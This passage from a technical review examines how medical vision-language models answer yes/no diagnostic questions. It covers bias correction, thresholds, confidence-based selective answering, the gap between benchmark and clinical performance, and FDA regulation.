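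A more basic problem is that "no" is the correct answer for a blank image. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 for a blank image and 0.05 for a healthy radiograph. Dividing the radiograph's probabilities by the blank image's, then rescaling them to sum to 1, raises "yes" from 0.05 to 0.84, so the correction creates a false alarm.

In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) asked MedGemma-27B for the three most likely of nine tissue types in a plain grey image. It nearly always ranked "background", meaning empty glass, first, with a probability of 0.70. That is a sensible description of an empty slide, so recalibrating by dividing out this probability would penalise the model for recognising one.

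Setting the cut-off at the average score of real, unlabelled radiographs avoids the need for blank images, but the result depends on the mix of patients. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, this cut-off could classify close to half of the images as positive. *Label Collapse* treats the batch average as a way to locate a bias, not as a correction to deploy.

Reordering the options avoids this problem too. One asks the question twice, with "yes" as option A and then as option B, and averages the two log-odds for "yes". A preference for A cancels if it adds a constant to the log-odds in the first order and subtracts the same constant in the second. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45 for "yes" have log-odds of 2.20 and −0.20, which average to 1.00, or a probability of 0.73. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) also uses runs in natural and reversed order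 for a correction called PriDe. Reordering can remove a preference for a letter or a position, but not a preference for the word "yes", which is among the options in both orders.

### Local thresholds and rescaled confidence

A hospital with labelled images of its own doesn't need to estimate the bias. It can choose a threshold for each finding directly:

answer "yes" to a finding if its probability is above t

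The hospital could set t at the highest value that still catches 90% of its labelled positive cases. Each finding needs its own t, and so does each model, because Clef and its backbone erred in opposite directions on lines and tubes.

The hard part is finding enough positive cases. At a prevalence of 2%, 500 labelled radiographs contain about 10 with the finding. If a threshold catches 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%.

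Rescaling changes the stated confidence and leaves the answers alone. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a number T fitted on labelled cases:

rescaled probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds / T))

With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.65 becomes 0.58. A probability of 0.50 stays at 0.50, so no answer changes.

This works for a model that is overconfident in both answers. The invented model was overconfident only when it printed 1. Images it gave a probability of 0.95 showed the finding 60% of the time, and those it gave 0.15 showed it 4% of the time. A T above 1 would move the 0.95 closer to the true rate but move the 0.15 further from it. Subtracting 1.4 from the log-odds would bring all four of the model's probabilities closer to the true rates, but would also change some answers.

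| Method | Token probabilities | Labelled local cases | Extra requests | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by a blank input | Needed | Not needed | At least one per question | The ranking for a finding |
| Averaging over option orders | Needed | Not needed | One per added order | A preference for "yes" |
| Threshold per finding | Needed, or another graded score | Needed | None | The ranking |
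| Temperature scaling | Needed, or stated confidence | Needed | None | The ranking and the answers |

Most of the evidence for dividing out a bias comes from text. The closest test on medical images is the correction by Yang and colleagues described earlier, which removed or reversed some apparent advantages of decision models over their backbones.

### Direct and step-by-step answers compared

Reasoning could in principle improve the ranking itself. Byun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, tested this with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small open model from 2024. They compared three ways to get a 0 or a 1:

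- The model classified the image directly.
- It reasoned step by step and then classified the image.
- It described the image without being asked for a diagnosis, and a second request turned the description into a 0 or a 1.

They ran each method once and also 16 times per image. With 16 runs, the share of replies that said 1 served as the score. These are the AUROCs for colorectal cancer on 1,974 microscope images and for diabetic retinopathy on 400 retinal photographs:

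| Method | Cancer: 1 run | Cancer: 16 runs | Retinopathy: 1 run | Retinopathy: 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.607 | 0.707 |
| Step by step | 0.475 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.672 |
| Describe, then diagnose | 0.544 | 0.653 | 0.570 | 0.705 |

With a single run, the direct answer scored best on both tasks. A score with only two values has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy, so step-by-step reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 47.5% on the cancer images, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

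Running the model 16 times helped every method, though not always by improving the answers. For direct answers, the share of 1s among 16 draws only estimates the model's probability for the token "1", which a single-token readout would provide in one request. The rise from 0.607 to 0.707 on retinal photographs therefore probably reflects information that the printed digit had discarded.

Describing the image first differs because each run produces a new description. This gave a real advantage over direct answers on the cancer images (0.653 against 0.562), but none on the retinal photographs. The description also had to be neutral. The AUROC on chest radiographs fell when the researchers told the model to list only features related to pneumonia. They suggest that naming the disease encourages the model to invent signs of it. The description experiment discussed earlier, which used a single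 description per image, hardly improved accuracy.

### Newer evidence on reasoning about images

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared short and step-by-step answers on five sets of medical image questions. One prompt asked for "a single word or phrase" and the other for reasoning followed by a final answer. These are average accuracies over the five sets:

| Model | Short answer | Step by step |
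|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% |

Short answers did better in 34 of the 35 comparisons, each of which tested one model on one question set. Step-by-step reasoning improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on general, non-medical questions.

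Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that misreads an image early on then reasons from its own faulty description. Several of their tests fit this. Blurring the images lowered accuracy more for step-by-step answers than for short ones. When they supplied the location of the relevant region and a stronger model's description on one radiology set, Qwen3-VL-8B's step-by-step accuracy rose from 66% to 84%, the same as for short answers with that help. But such a description may contain the answer, so the gain doesn't show that the model reasoned better about what it detected.

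Faulty reasoning may not explain all of the loss. Some of the questions were open-ended, and a long reply may end in wording that the scoring does not accept. Short answers also kept more of their accuracy than long ones when Wu and colleagues removed the images, so part of their advantage may come from guesses based on the question.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answer, so an early mistake can carry through to the printed character. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "present" to "absent", and let the model continue from there. When the change implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma-4B in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content changed at most 3.3% of answers. Swapping left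 and right had less effect than other clinical changes. LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match in 17% of cases and MedGemma's in 47%.

Models trained to reason do not clearly outperform others on images either. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The two reasoning models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, had balanced accuracies of 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.66 for Gemma-4-12B, which answered without reasoning. Reasoning also needed many tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B finished on only 66.8% of the slices.

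Yang and colleagues found a similar split between text and images. Generative models that could reason were 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate than their decision-model counterparts on clinical judgements from text. For image tasks, the paper gives only one difference, 0.4 points. As the rare-anatomy tests also showed, a larger reasoning budget doesn't supply visual evidence the model failed to extract.

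### The cost of a strict output format

Earlier research on output formats mostly used text. According to Sinhal and colleagues, Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict formats made reasoning worse but often helped classification, raising accuracy on a medical diagnosis set by 11 to 30 points. In 2026, Lee and colleagues traced most of the loss from structured output to the written instruction, not to software that restricts which tokens a model can produce. Fan found the same year that such instructions barely affected strong models but made weaker ones less accurate, partly because their replies ran out of tokens.

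Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B to classify small patches of colorectal tissue images into nine types, varying only the requested reply. In one prompt, they asked for the three most likely types with probabilities. In another, they asked for probabilities for all nine and forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. In the third, they asked for all nine probabilities without that ban. The table gives accuracy among readable replies on 1,800 patches from each of two sets, the second from another hospital. Random guessing would score 11%.

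| Requested reply | First set | Second set | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most likely types | 38.7% | 39.5% | 37 |
| All nine, with the ban | 17.8% | 19.6% | 86 |
| All nine, without the ban | 38.2% | 39.9% | 470 to 480 |

The one-sentence ban in the prompt cut MedGemma's accuracy by about half, and the model assigned more than three quarters of the patches to a single tissue type. Raising the token limit made no difference, so truncated replies don't explain the drop.

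The researchers can't tell which part of the ban lowered accuracy, but they suspect the ban on reasoning, since the model wrote far more once they removed it. However, the list of three in the first row left almost no room for reasoning and still matched the accuracy of the long replies, so forbidding the model to choose an answer may have mattered more.

A one-character answer requires a choice, so it avoids that problem, although the study did not test one-character replies. The effect was mostly limited to MedGemma. When unreadable replies counted as errors, MedGemma scored 20 to 21 points lower with the banned format than with the list of three, while Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 scored only 2 to 5 points lower. A format that works for one model can fail badly on another with similar accuracy.

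### Coverage and accuracy

If neither correction nor reasoning makes every answer dependable, a model could answer only the images it is most likely to get right. This is selective answering. Software accepts an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and refers the image to a doctor otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted answers / all images

selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

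A higher threshold lowers coverage. It lowers the risk as well only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The hundred invented cases show how this can fail:

| Accepted answers | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% |
| Confidence of at least 0.75 | 85% | 13% |
| Confidence of at least 0.85 | 65% | 12% |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 15% | 40% |
| Every 0, whatever the confidence | 70% | 7% |

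The strictest confidence threshold accepts the least accurate answers, because the model was overconfident when it answered 1. Accepting every 0 works better than any threshold and doesn't need a confidence score. The doctor then reads the 30 images marked 1, which include 15 of the 20 pneumothoraces. The other 5 were marked 0, so the doctor doesn't read them.

### Stated confidence as a filter

When software doesn't show token probabilities, the easiest confidence score to get is a number the model writes next to its answer. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested these scores, which ranged from 0 to 100, on 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour. Annotations marked tumour or treatment-related change on 70% of the slices. For each model, the researchers tried every threshold to find the one that accepted the most slices within an error limit.

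| Model | Coverage at 5% errors | At 10% | At 20% | At 20%, accepting a whole answer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 24% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

None of the eight models had a confidence threshold that kept errors to 5%, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. The last column shows a rule that ignores confidence, such as accepting every "yes". For Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, this kind of rule covered more slices than any threshold did. Temperature scaling would not change the threshold results, because it keeps the slices in the same order of confidence.

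The reference labels came from annotations of the full set of scans, and some annotated changes may not be visible on the slice the model received. The researchers therefore repeated the test on four models, using large lesions and negative slices far from any annotation. Coverage at the 5% limit stayed at zero.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave. Across patients and healthy volunteers, its average was 0.97 for both right and wrong "yes" answers and 0.905 for both right and wrong "no" answers. The researchers separate this effect from any real ability to recognise errors. The part of the covariance between confidence and correctness that comes from the answer alone is:

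q(1 − q) × (mean confidence in "yes" − mean confidence in "no") × (PPV − NPV)

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. For Gemma-4-12B, PPV − NPV was about +0.38 among the patients, so higher confidence was associated with correct answers. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the difference is −1 and higher confidence was associated with wrong answers (correlation −0.82).

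A threshold that works in one clinic can fail in another where positive slices are rarer. The researchers calculated that 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong in the patient sample, but that 81% would be wrong if only one slice in ten were positive.

Low confidence was not a useful sign of small lesions either. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest.

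### Token probabilities as a filter

Token probabilities did better in the colorectal study. Sinhal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the five most probable tokens at the start of MedGemma-27B's answer. This entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 on the full first set and 0.71 on the second. The probabilities MedGemma wrote out for its three most likely types had AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.68. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on the first set, no better than chance.

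The researchers also averaged accuracy over all coverage levels, from accepting one patch to accepting all of them. Ordering the patches by token entropy raised this average by 18 percentage points over a random order in both sets. Ordering them by the written probabilities raised it by 5 and 13 points. With an AUROC of 0.72, a randomly chosen wrong answer still looks more certain than a randomly chosen right one 28% of the time.

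*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), which studies the same kind of tissue images, reports similar findings for stated confidence but less favourable ones for token probabilities. Filtering by MedGemma-27B's stated confidence did worse than a rule based only on the predicted tissue type. In one analysis of images from outside the main dataset, a token-based score did worse than random ordering, because the model was most confident about the tissue type it recognised worst. That result was not robust once the analysis accounted for similarities between patches from the same slide. When tissue types were weighted by their natural frequency, a token-based score beat random ordering on both sets of images.

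Khanmohammadi and colleagues made a broader comparison of nine confidence measures, using five models and three sets of medical questions. According to a summary by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, token-based scores and classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors often supported safer automation than stated confidence, but the results varied strongly by model and subject. For decision models, Yang and colleagues report that withholding the less confident half of the answers raised accuracy on image tasks from 0.66–0.70 to 0.79–0.91, which still left 9–21% of the accepted answers wrong.

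### Letting the model itself decline

A prompt can also offer "unsure" or "none of the above" as an option, and doing so requires no access to probabilities. Models rarely choose it when they should. In the rare-anatomy tests, they chose "Unsure" no more often for images they usually got wrong than for other images.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* included "none of the above" as an answer to questions about breast density and degree of suspicion, then removed the mammogram or replaced it with a blank or unrelated image. Two models, from the InternVL and Qwen families, chose that option much more often without the real mammogram. Lingshu did so only when an unrelated photograph replaced the mammogram, and MedGemma hardly ever chose the option.

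Models can also decline to answer on the wrong images. In the colorectal study, the format with the ban sometimes made MedGemma assign a probability of 0 to all nine tissue types, which amounts to a refusal. Nearly all of its unreadable replies were refusals of this kind. Replies were unreadable for 46% of fat patches in the first set and 17% of empty background patches, compared with 8% overall. These two types have the least texture, so the model was responding more to a lack of visual detail than to the difficulty of the diagnosis.

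Training can make a model deny disease or decline to answer more often, but the model can also do so when the image shows disease, as the model trained on erased lesions did with pneumothorax. Users therefore have to count both the errors a model avoids and the images showing disease for which it denies disease or declines to answer.

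## From benchmark accuracy to clinical performance

Yang and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in medicine. Only 5% of the studies used data from patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions. Their own study, from October 2026, shows how much scores depend on whether a test resembles a knowledge exam or patient care.

### From exam questions to CT scans

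The study covers 86 tasks and 179,111 cases in 20 languages. Eight tasks are translations of others. The researchers sorted the remaining 78 into six groups, ran four decision models on each task, and then summarised the results. The table shows averages for the best of the four. The last column rescales balanced accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Group | Tasks | AUROC | Rescaled balanced accuracy |
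|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 16 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Understanding text | 13 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Clinical judgement from text | 6 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Type of scan, body part, image quality | 12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Findings on two-dimensional images | 22 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Findings on CT and MRI volumes | 9 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

On a yes-or-no question, a rescaled value of 0.20 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 60%. Choosing the best model for each task after seeing the results inflates the scores slightly. Jev 1.14, the best single model on two-dimensional findings, averaged 0.83 on them.

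Some tasks ask for the same information from a written report and from an image. These are the best AUROCs for three such pairs:

| What the model had to identify | From the report | From the image |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on chest radiographs | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Findings on chest CT | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Degree of suspicion in breast imaging | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The two columns use different sets of cases, so the gaps are approximate. They still suggest that the models interpreted the terms correctly but had trouble with the images.

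Performance also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Among the nine CT and MRI tasks, the best AUROC was 0.90 for bleeding in the head but 0.59 for neck fractures, and it was below 0.60 on four tasks. The models accept at most four images per request, so the researchers sent each scan as separate slices 3 to 10 mm apart, and a small finding can lie between two slices.

### Comparisons with clinicians and reasoning models

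The best decision model matched or beat the best published result in 13 of 26 cases on text tasks, compared with 8 of 35 on image tasks. Clinicians or expert annotators did better than the best model on 6 of the 10 tasks that allowed a comparison. For significant prostate cancer on MRI, radiologists had an AUROC of 0.86 and the best model 0.59. Models also did worse than clinicians on some text tasks that require judgement. For example, triage nurses assigned the right level of urgency to 85% of emergency patients, compared with 56% for the best model.

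Yang and colleagues compared three of the decision models with generative models from the same families, which could reason before they answered. Across 32 text and two-dimensional image tasks, the generative models' balanced accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points higher, but they took 11 to 76 times as long. That gain is small compared with the difference in accuracy between reading a report and reading an image. The study did not include the largest generative models, which would probably score higher on many tasks.

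To test whether the decision models' design helped, the researchers read answer probabilities directly from the two models' backbones on 20 tasks. Clef did better than its backbone on 12 tasks and worse on 7, while the smaller Clef-flash did better than its own on 14 and worse on 5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the correction for option bias described earlier further weakened the evidence that the design helped. The poor results on scans are therefore unlikely to be specific to decision models.

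### Board examinations and hospital images

General-purpose models now pass radiology board examinations, which include many images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.0%, above the average human examinee's 72.9%. It also cites a score of 59% for GPT-4o on 222 image-based board questions.

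Their own test used 180 images from a German university hospital, divided equally among radiographs, CT and MRI. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they asked seven models for the most likely diagnosis, with no options to choose from. GPT-4o was right 13% of the time when given only the image and 33% when the prompt also gave the patient's age, sex and complaint. Gemini 2.0, the best of the seven, was right 22% and 36% of the time. Two radiologists had picked the one image from each examination that showed the disease most clearly, so the models did not have to search for it.

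Explanations were a poor guide to correctness. In 172 of 180 cases, the radiologists judged that Gemini 2.0's description of the image fit its diagnosis, but most of those diagnoses were wrong.

Part of the gap between 59% and 33% comes from the answer options, which let a model rule out unlikely diseases or guess. The cases also differ. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the options but kept the images and a detailed history, averaging 833 words. Its 625 cases come from medical journals and teaching archives, and many are rare or atypical. GPT-4o's first suggestion matched the main diagnosis in 41% of cases when compared by disease code and 35% when compared by meaning. Even with ten suggestions per case, most of the 23 models scored below 50%.

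An examination score shows that a model can combine a description of a patient, a few selected images and a list of options, but not how often it would notice a finding on an ordinary radiograph.

### Five models, one prompt and opposite errors

*Performance of multimodal large language models* (2026) comes closer to that question with a test of bone lesions. Radiologists and software engineers in Türkiye ran five models on 3,646 radiographs between December 2025 and March 2026. In the prompt, they gave the patient's age and sex, told the model that it was a radiologist, and told it to answer without explanation whether a lesion was present and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant.

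| Model | Sensitivity for any lesion | Specificity | Accuracy | Malignant tumours called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 29% |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 85% |
| Always "lesion" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the models in the pneumothorax study. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer, since half of its test images showed a tumour. However, it recognised fewer than a third of the malignant tumours as malignant.

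Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 85% of the 228 malignant radiographs, but mainly because it labelled so many radiographs malignant. Its F1 score for malignancy was 0.191, which implies that it applied the label to roughly 1,800 of the 3,646 radiographs and was right only about 11% of the time. Another model given the same prompt missed cancers instead, so a hospital could not have predicted either error from the prompt's wording.

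### The same models on two sources of cases

A change of image source can lower scores even when the diseases stay the same. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 cases from a hospital's teaching library and 800 from published atlases, each with two to eight microscope images of tissue. In the table, the diagnosis score gives 100 points for the right disease and 50 for a closely related one. A missed malignancy is a cancer, including an early, non-invasive one, that the model called benign or not a tumour.

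| Model | Diagnosis score: teaching | Atlas | Malignancies missed: teaching | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.2 | 41.6 | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43.9 | 28.8 | 10.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 | 27.6 | 19.4% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 19.8 | 33.6% | 46.4% |

The atlases include many diseases that the teaching library lacks, which explains part of the drop. For the 347 diseases found in both, the four models' diagnosis score was still 11.5 points lower on the atlas cases. The 28 open models in the study scored much lower than these four, and about the same on both sources.

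The researchers had expected the atlas cases to be easier, because editors choose typical examples. Atlas cases have fewer images, but the gap remained when the number of images was equal. Differences in print quality and in the incorrect answer options might contribute, but the study can't separate their effects. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap, since a published atlas is more likely than a hospital's private library to be in a model's training data. The models ranked similarly on both sources, but their scores differed, so a hospital can't assume that a published accuracy will hold for its own images.

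Zhang and colleagues also asked each multiple-choice question ten times, so that every option appeared once in every position. The highest accuracy on the teaching cases was 78.3% for single answers and 61.7% when a case counted only if all ten answers were right. If the errors had fallen at random, about 9% of cases (0.783¹⁰) would have passed the stricter test. Most correct diagnoses were stable, but for roughly one case in six, whether the model answered correctly depended on the order of the options. The highest score for an open model on the stricter test was 17.9%.

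### Ten models against the ward's own diagnoses

The most favourable clinical evidence for general-purpose models comes from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the records of former inpatients. All ten models' diagnoses scored higher than those the ward had recorded.

The models received much more than images. Each record contained the doctors' notes, vital signs, laboratory results and scans, together with the radiologists' written reports on those scans. The researchers excluded patients whose records lacked an essential investigation, such as a brain scan after a suspected stroke. (The paper dates every run to October 2025, but it lists a version of GPT-5.1 from 13 November, so some runs must have been later.)

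Pairs of senior specialists reviewed 300 of the cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, then rated every answer against the specialists' diagnosis on scales from 1 to 5. The combined score weights the diagnosis at 40%, the safety of treating the patient based on it at 40% and the list of alternative diagnoses at 20%.

| | Diagnosis | Alternatives | Safety | Combined |
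|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (highest) | 3.36 | 3.04 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (lowest) | 2.91 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 2.87 |
| Ward | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.54 | 2.50 |

There are several reasons to suspect that this scoring favoured the models, but most of them don't overturn the result:

- All three judges were also among the ten models tested. None favoured its own diagnoses, however, and Claude Opus 4.1 came last. On diagnosis, the judges' ratings also agreed with the specialists' ratings better than those of a second panel of doctors did (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.40).
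- Ward notes often had no proper list of alternatives, which lowered the ward's combined score. Without that component, the ward would average 2.63 and Claude Opus 4.1 about 2.95.
- The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed. On the other 139, drawn largely at random, the ward scored 2.63 and the lowest model 2.95.

A harder problem is that the ward's doctors worked under time pressure and with incomplete information, while the models received an assembled record of the whole admission. The comparison therefore shows that a model reviewing the record afterwards could catch errors, but not that it would have done better in the doctors' place.

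The result is also weak evidence of how well the models read images. The researchers first supplied the radiologists' reports, by mistake, at a resolution too low to read. When they repeated the runs with readable reports, six of the seven models they compared scored higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2.90 to 3.28 on a version of the combined score that includes reasoning. The models had the scans in both runs, so the readable reports gave them information they had failed to extract from the scans. Measuring how much the images contributed would require scores for records without scans, which the paper doesn't give.

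The models were also not safe enough to use alone. Between 10% and 18% of their answers fell below the study's threshold for serious risk, compared with 22% of the ward's. The two Claude models also returned no diagnosis for about a third of patients, mostly because the records exceeded their limit of 100 images. The averages exclude those patients.

Even the specialists' diagnoses were open to dispute. The most senior doctors reviewed the 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when both were judged against the senior doctors' conclusions. The sample is small and deliberately extreme, but it shows that a model's correct diagnosis can be marked wrong.

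### What separates a benchmark from practice

Some features of benchmarks make the task easier than clinical work, and others make it harder.

**The mix of patients** usually makes a benchmark easier than clinical practice. Tumours were present in 49.8% of the bone radiographs. If only 1% had shown tumours, about 8% of GPT-5.2's positive answers would be right. Yang and colleagues also enriched some of their samples with rare classes. AUROC, sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on prevalence, but they depend on which healthy and diseased patients the sample includes.

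Negative cases in benchmarks are often too easy. The bone dataset contrasts tumours with normal bones, but clinicians must also distinguish tumours from healing fractures and infections. Suppose a model falsely reports a pneumothorax on 5% of normal radiographs and on 20% of radiographs that show another disease. Its specificity is 95% on a benchmark with only normal negatives, but 87.5% in a hospital where half of the patients without a pneumothorax have another disease, which means two and a half times as many false alarms.

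Labels taken from radiology reports can distort scores because the reports were written for another purpose. Radiologists may leave out an old, harmless finding, so a model that detects it is marked wrong. They may also report something they know only from an earlier scan, which no reader could find in the image.

Public images may also have been in a model's training data. Yang and colleagues accept that this could have raised their results, especially on text. Zhang and colleagues searched 228,899 public pathology images and found no near-duplicates of their own, although their method would miss cropped copies.

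Reduced resolution makes the task harder. Yang and colleagues shrank mammograms to 1,024 pixels on the longer side, so the tiny calcium deposits that can signal cancer cover only a few pixels. Their results suggest that the effect of resolution varies by disease. On one set of retinal photographs, Jev 1.14 received sharper versions than the other models and had an AUROC of 0.86 for grading diabetic damage, against 0.57 to 0.70 for the others. On a second set, where its images were no sharper than theirs, it scored 0.83 and Clef-flash 0.82. Sharper images did not clearly improve results for melanoma, pneumonia in children or cross-sectional scans of the retina.

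Models are also at a disadvantage when they get a single image without a history or earlier scans. In the hospital test by von der Stück and colleagues, adding a sentence about the patient raised average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. Radiologists normally have that information, several views and often an earlier scan. Benchmarks that withhold all this may underestimate what a model could do, but adding text makes it harder to tell whether the model used the image.

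**The costs of errors** don't appear in accuracy at all. If a missed pneumothorax is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, a model with well-calibrated probabilities should report one whenever its probability is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 20) = 0.048

The hundred invented cases from the first section show how much the choice of threshold matters. The model's probabilities for these cases are not well calibrated, so the table counts the errors at each threshold.

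| "Yes" if the probability is above | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, with a miss costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11 | 6 | 0.83 | 226 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 15 | 0.80 | 115 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 32 | 0.66 | 72 |
| 0 (always "yes") | 0 | 80 | 0.20 | 80 |

The threshold with the best accuracy does the most harm when errors are weighted by their consequences. How much weight a missed diagnosis should get relative to a false alarm depends on what happens after a positive result. A false alarm that moves a radiograph up the queue wastes a few minutes, while one that leads to a chest drain can injure the patient.

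### What clinical evidence looks like

External validation means testing a finished system on patients from hospitals that were not involved in its development. For a pneumothorax detector, a strong study would fix the threshold in advance, include every eligible chest radiograph over some period, and use CT to settle doubtful cases. It would report small and large pneumothoraces separately, because their treatment differs. The evaluation of the commercial chest X-ray tool described earlier had some of the value of such a study, because it showed how many missed cases and false alarms to expect at each threshold. The results were unfavorable, but a hospital could use them for planning. None of the tests of general-purpose models discussed so far provides this information for pneumothorax.

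A randomised trial can show what happens when doctors use a system, which even a good validation study doesn't. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. The AI-supported readings detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard readings, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

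The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two rounds of screening. A screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, but if the extra detections include dangerous tumours, fewer interval cancers should follow. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is at least as good as the standard method, but does not show whether it prevents more late diagnoses.

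The trial avoided most of the problems described in the previous section. The women came from an ordinary screening programme, with cancer at its natural prevalence, and radiologists made the decisions. Follow-up revealed cancers that every reader had missed, which labels taken from the original reports could not have revealed. However, the result applies only to one screening system and its workflow, and does not support asking a general-purpose model whether a mammogram shows cancer.

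### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should disclose so that readers can judge and repeat a study. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, covers studies that use large language models. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy with AI, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

The bone lesion study followed the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline. Its paper includes the whole prompt, which the researchers chose using 100 separate images, as well as the dated versions of the commercial models and the testing period. Better reporting lets readers see how a benchmark differs from a clinic, though it doesn't make the two more alike. Here, for example, half of the images showed tumours and each case had only one view.

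For one-character answers, useful details to report include the order of the options, the rule for extracting the character, the number of refusals and repeated requests, and the score from always giving the same answer. Without these details, readers can't separate diagnostic skill from the effects described in the earlier sections.

### Regulation in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to analyse medical images as a medical device. It exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but the first condition listed in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* excludes any product intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". A tool that prints 1 or 0 for pneumothorax would not qualify, however simple its output.

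The FDA has begun to clear image software built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In September 2026, it cleared a product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026), including lung nodules and pneumothorax (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The developers trained the software on a large number of chest radiographs, so it is a specialised product rather than a general-purpose model with a medical prompt.

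Software that drafts whole radiology reports is at an earlier stage. Three companies received the FDA's breakthrough designation for such products in 2026, which speeds up review but does not permit sale:

- Cognita in March, for a vision-language model that reads chest radiographs, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*.
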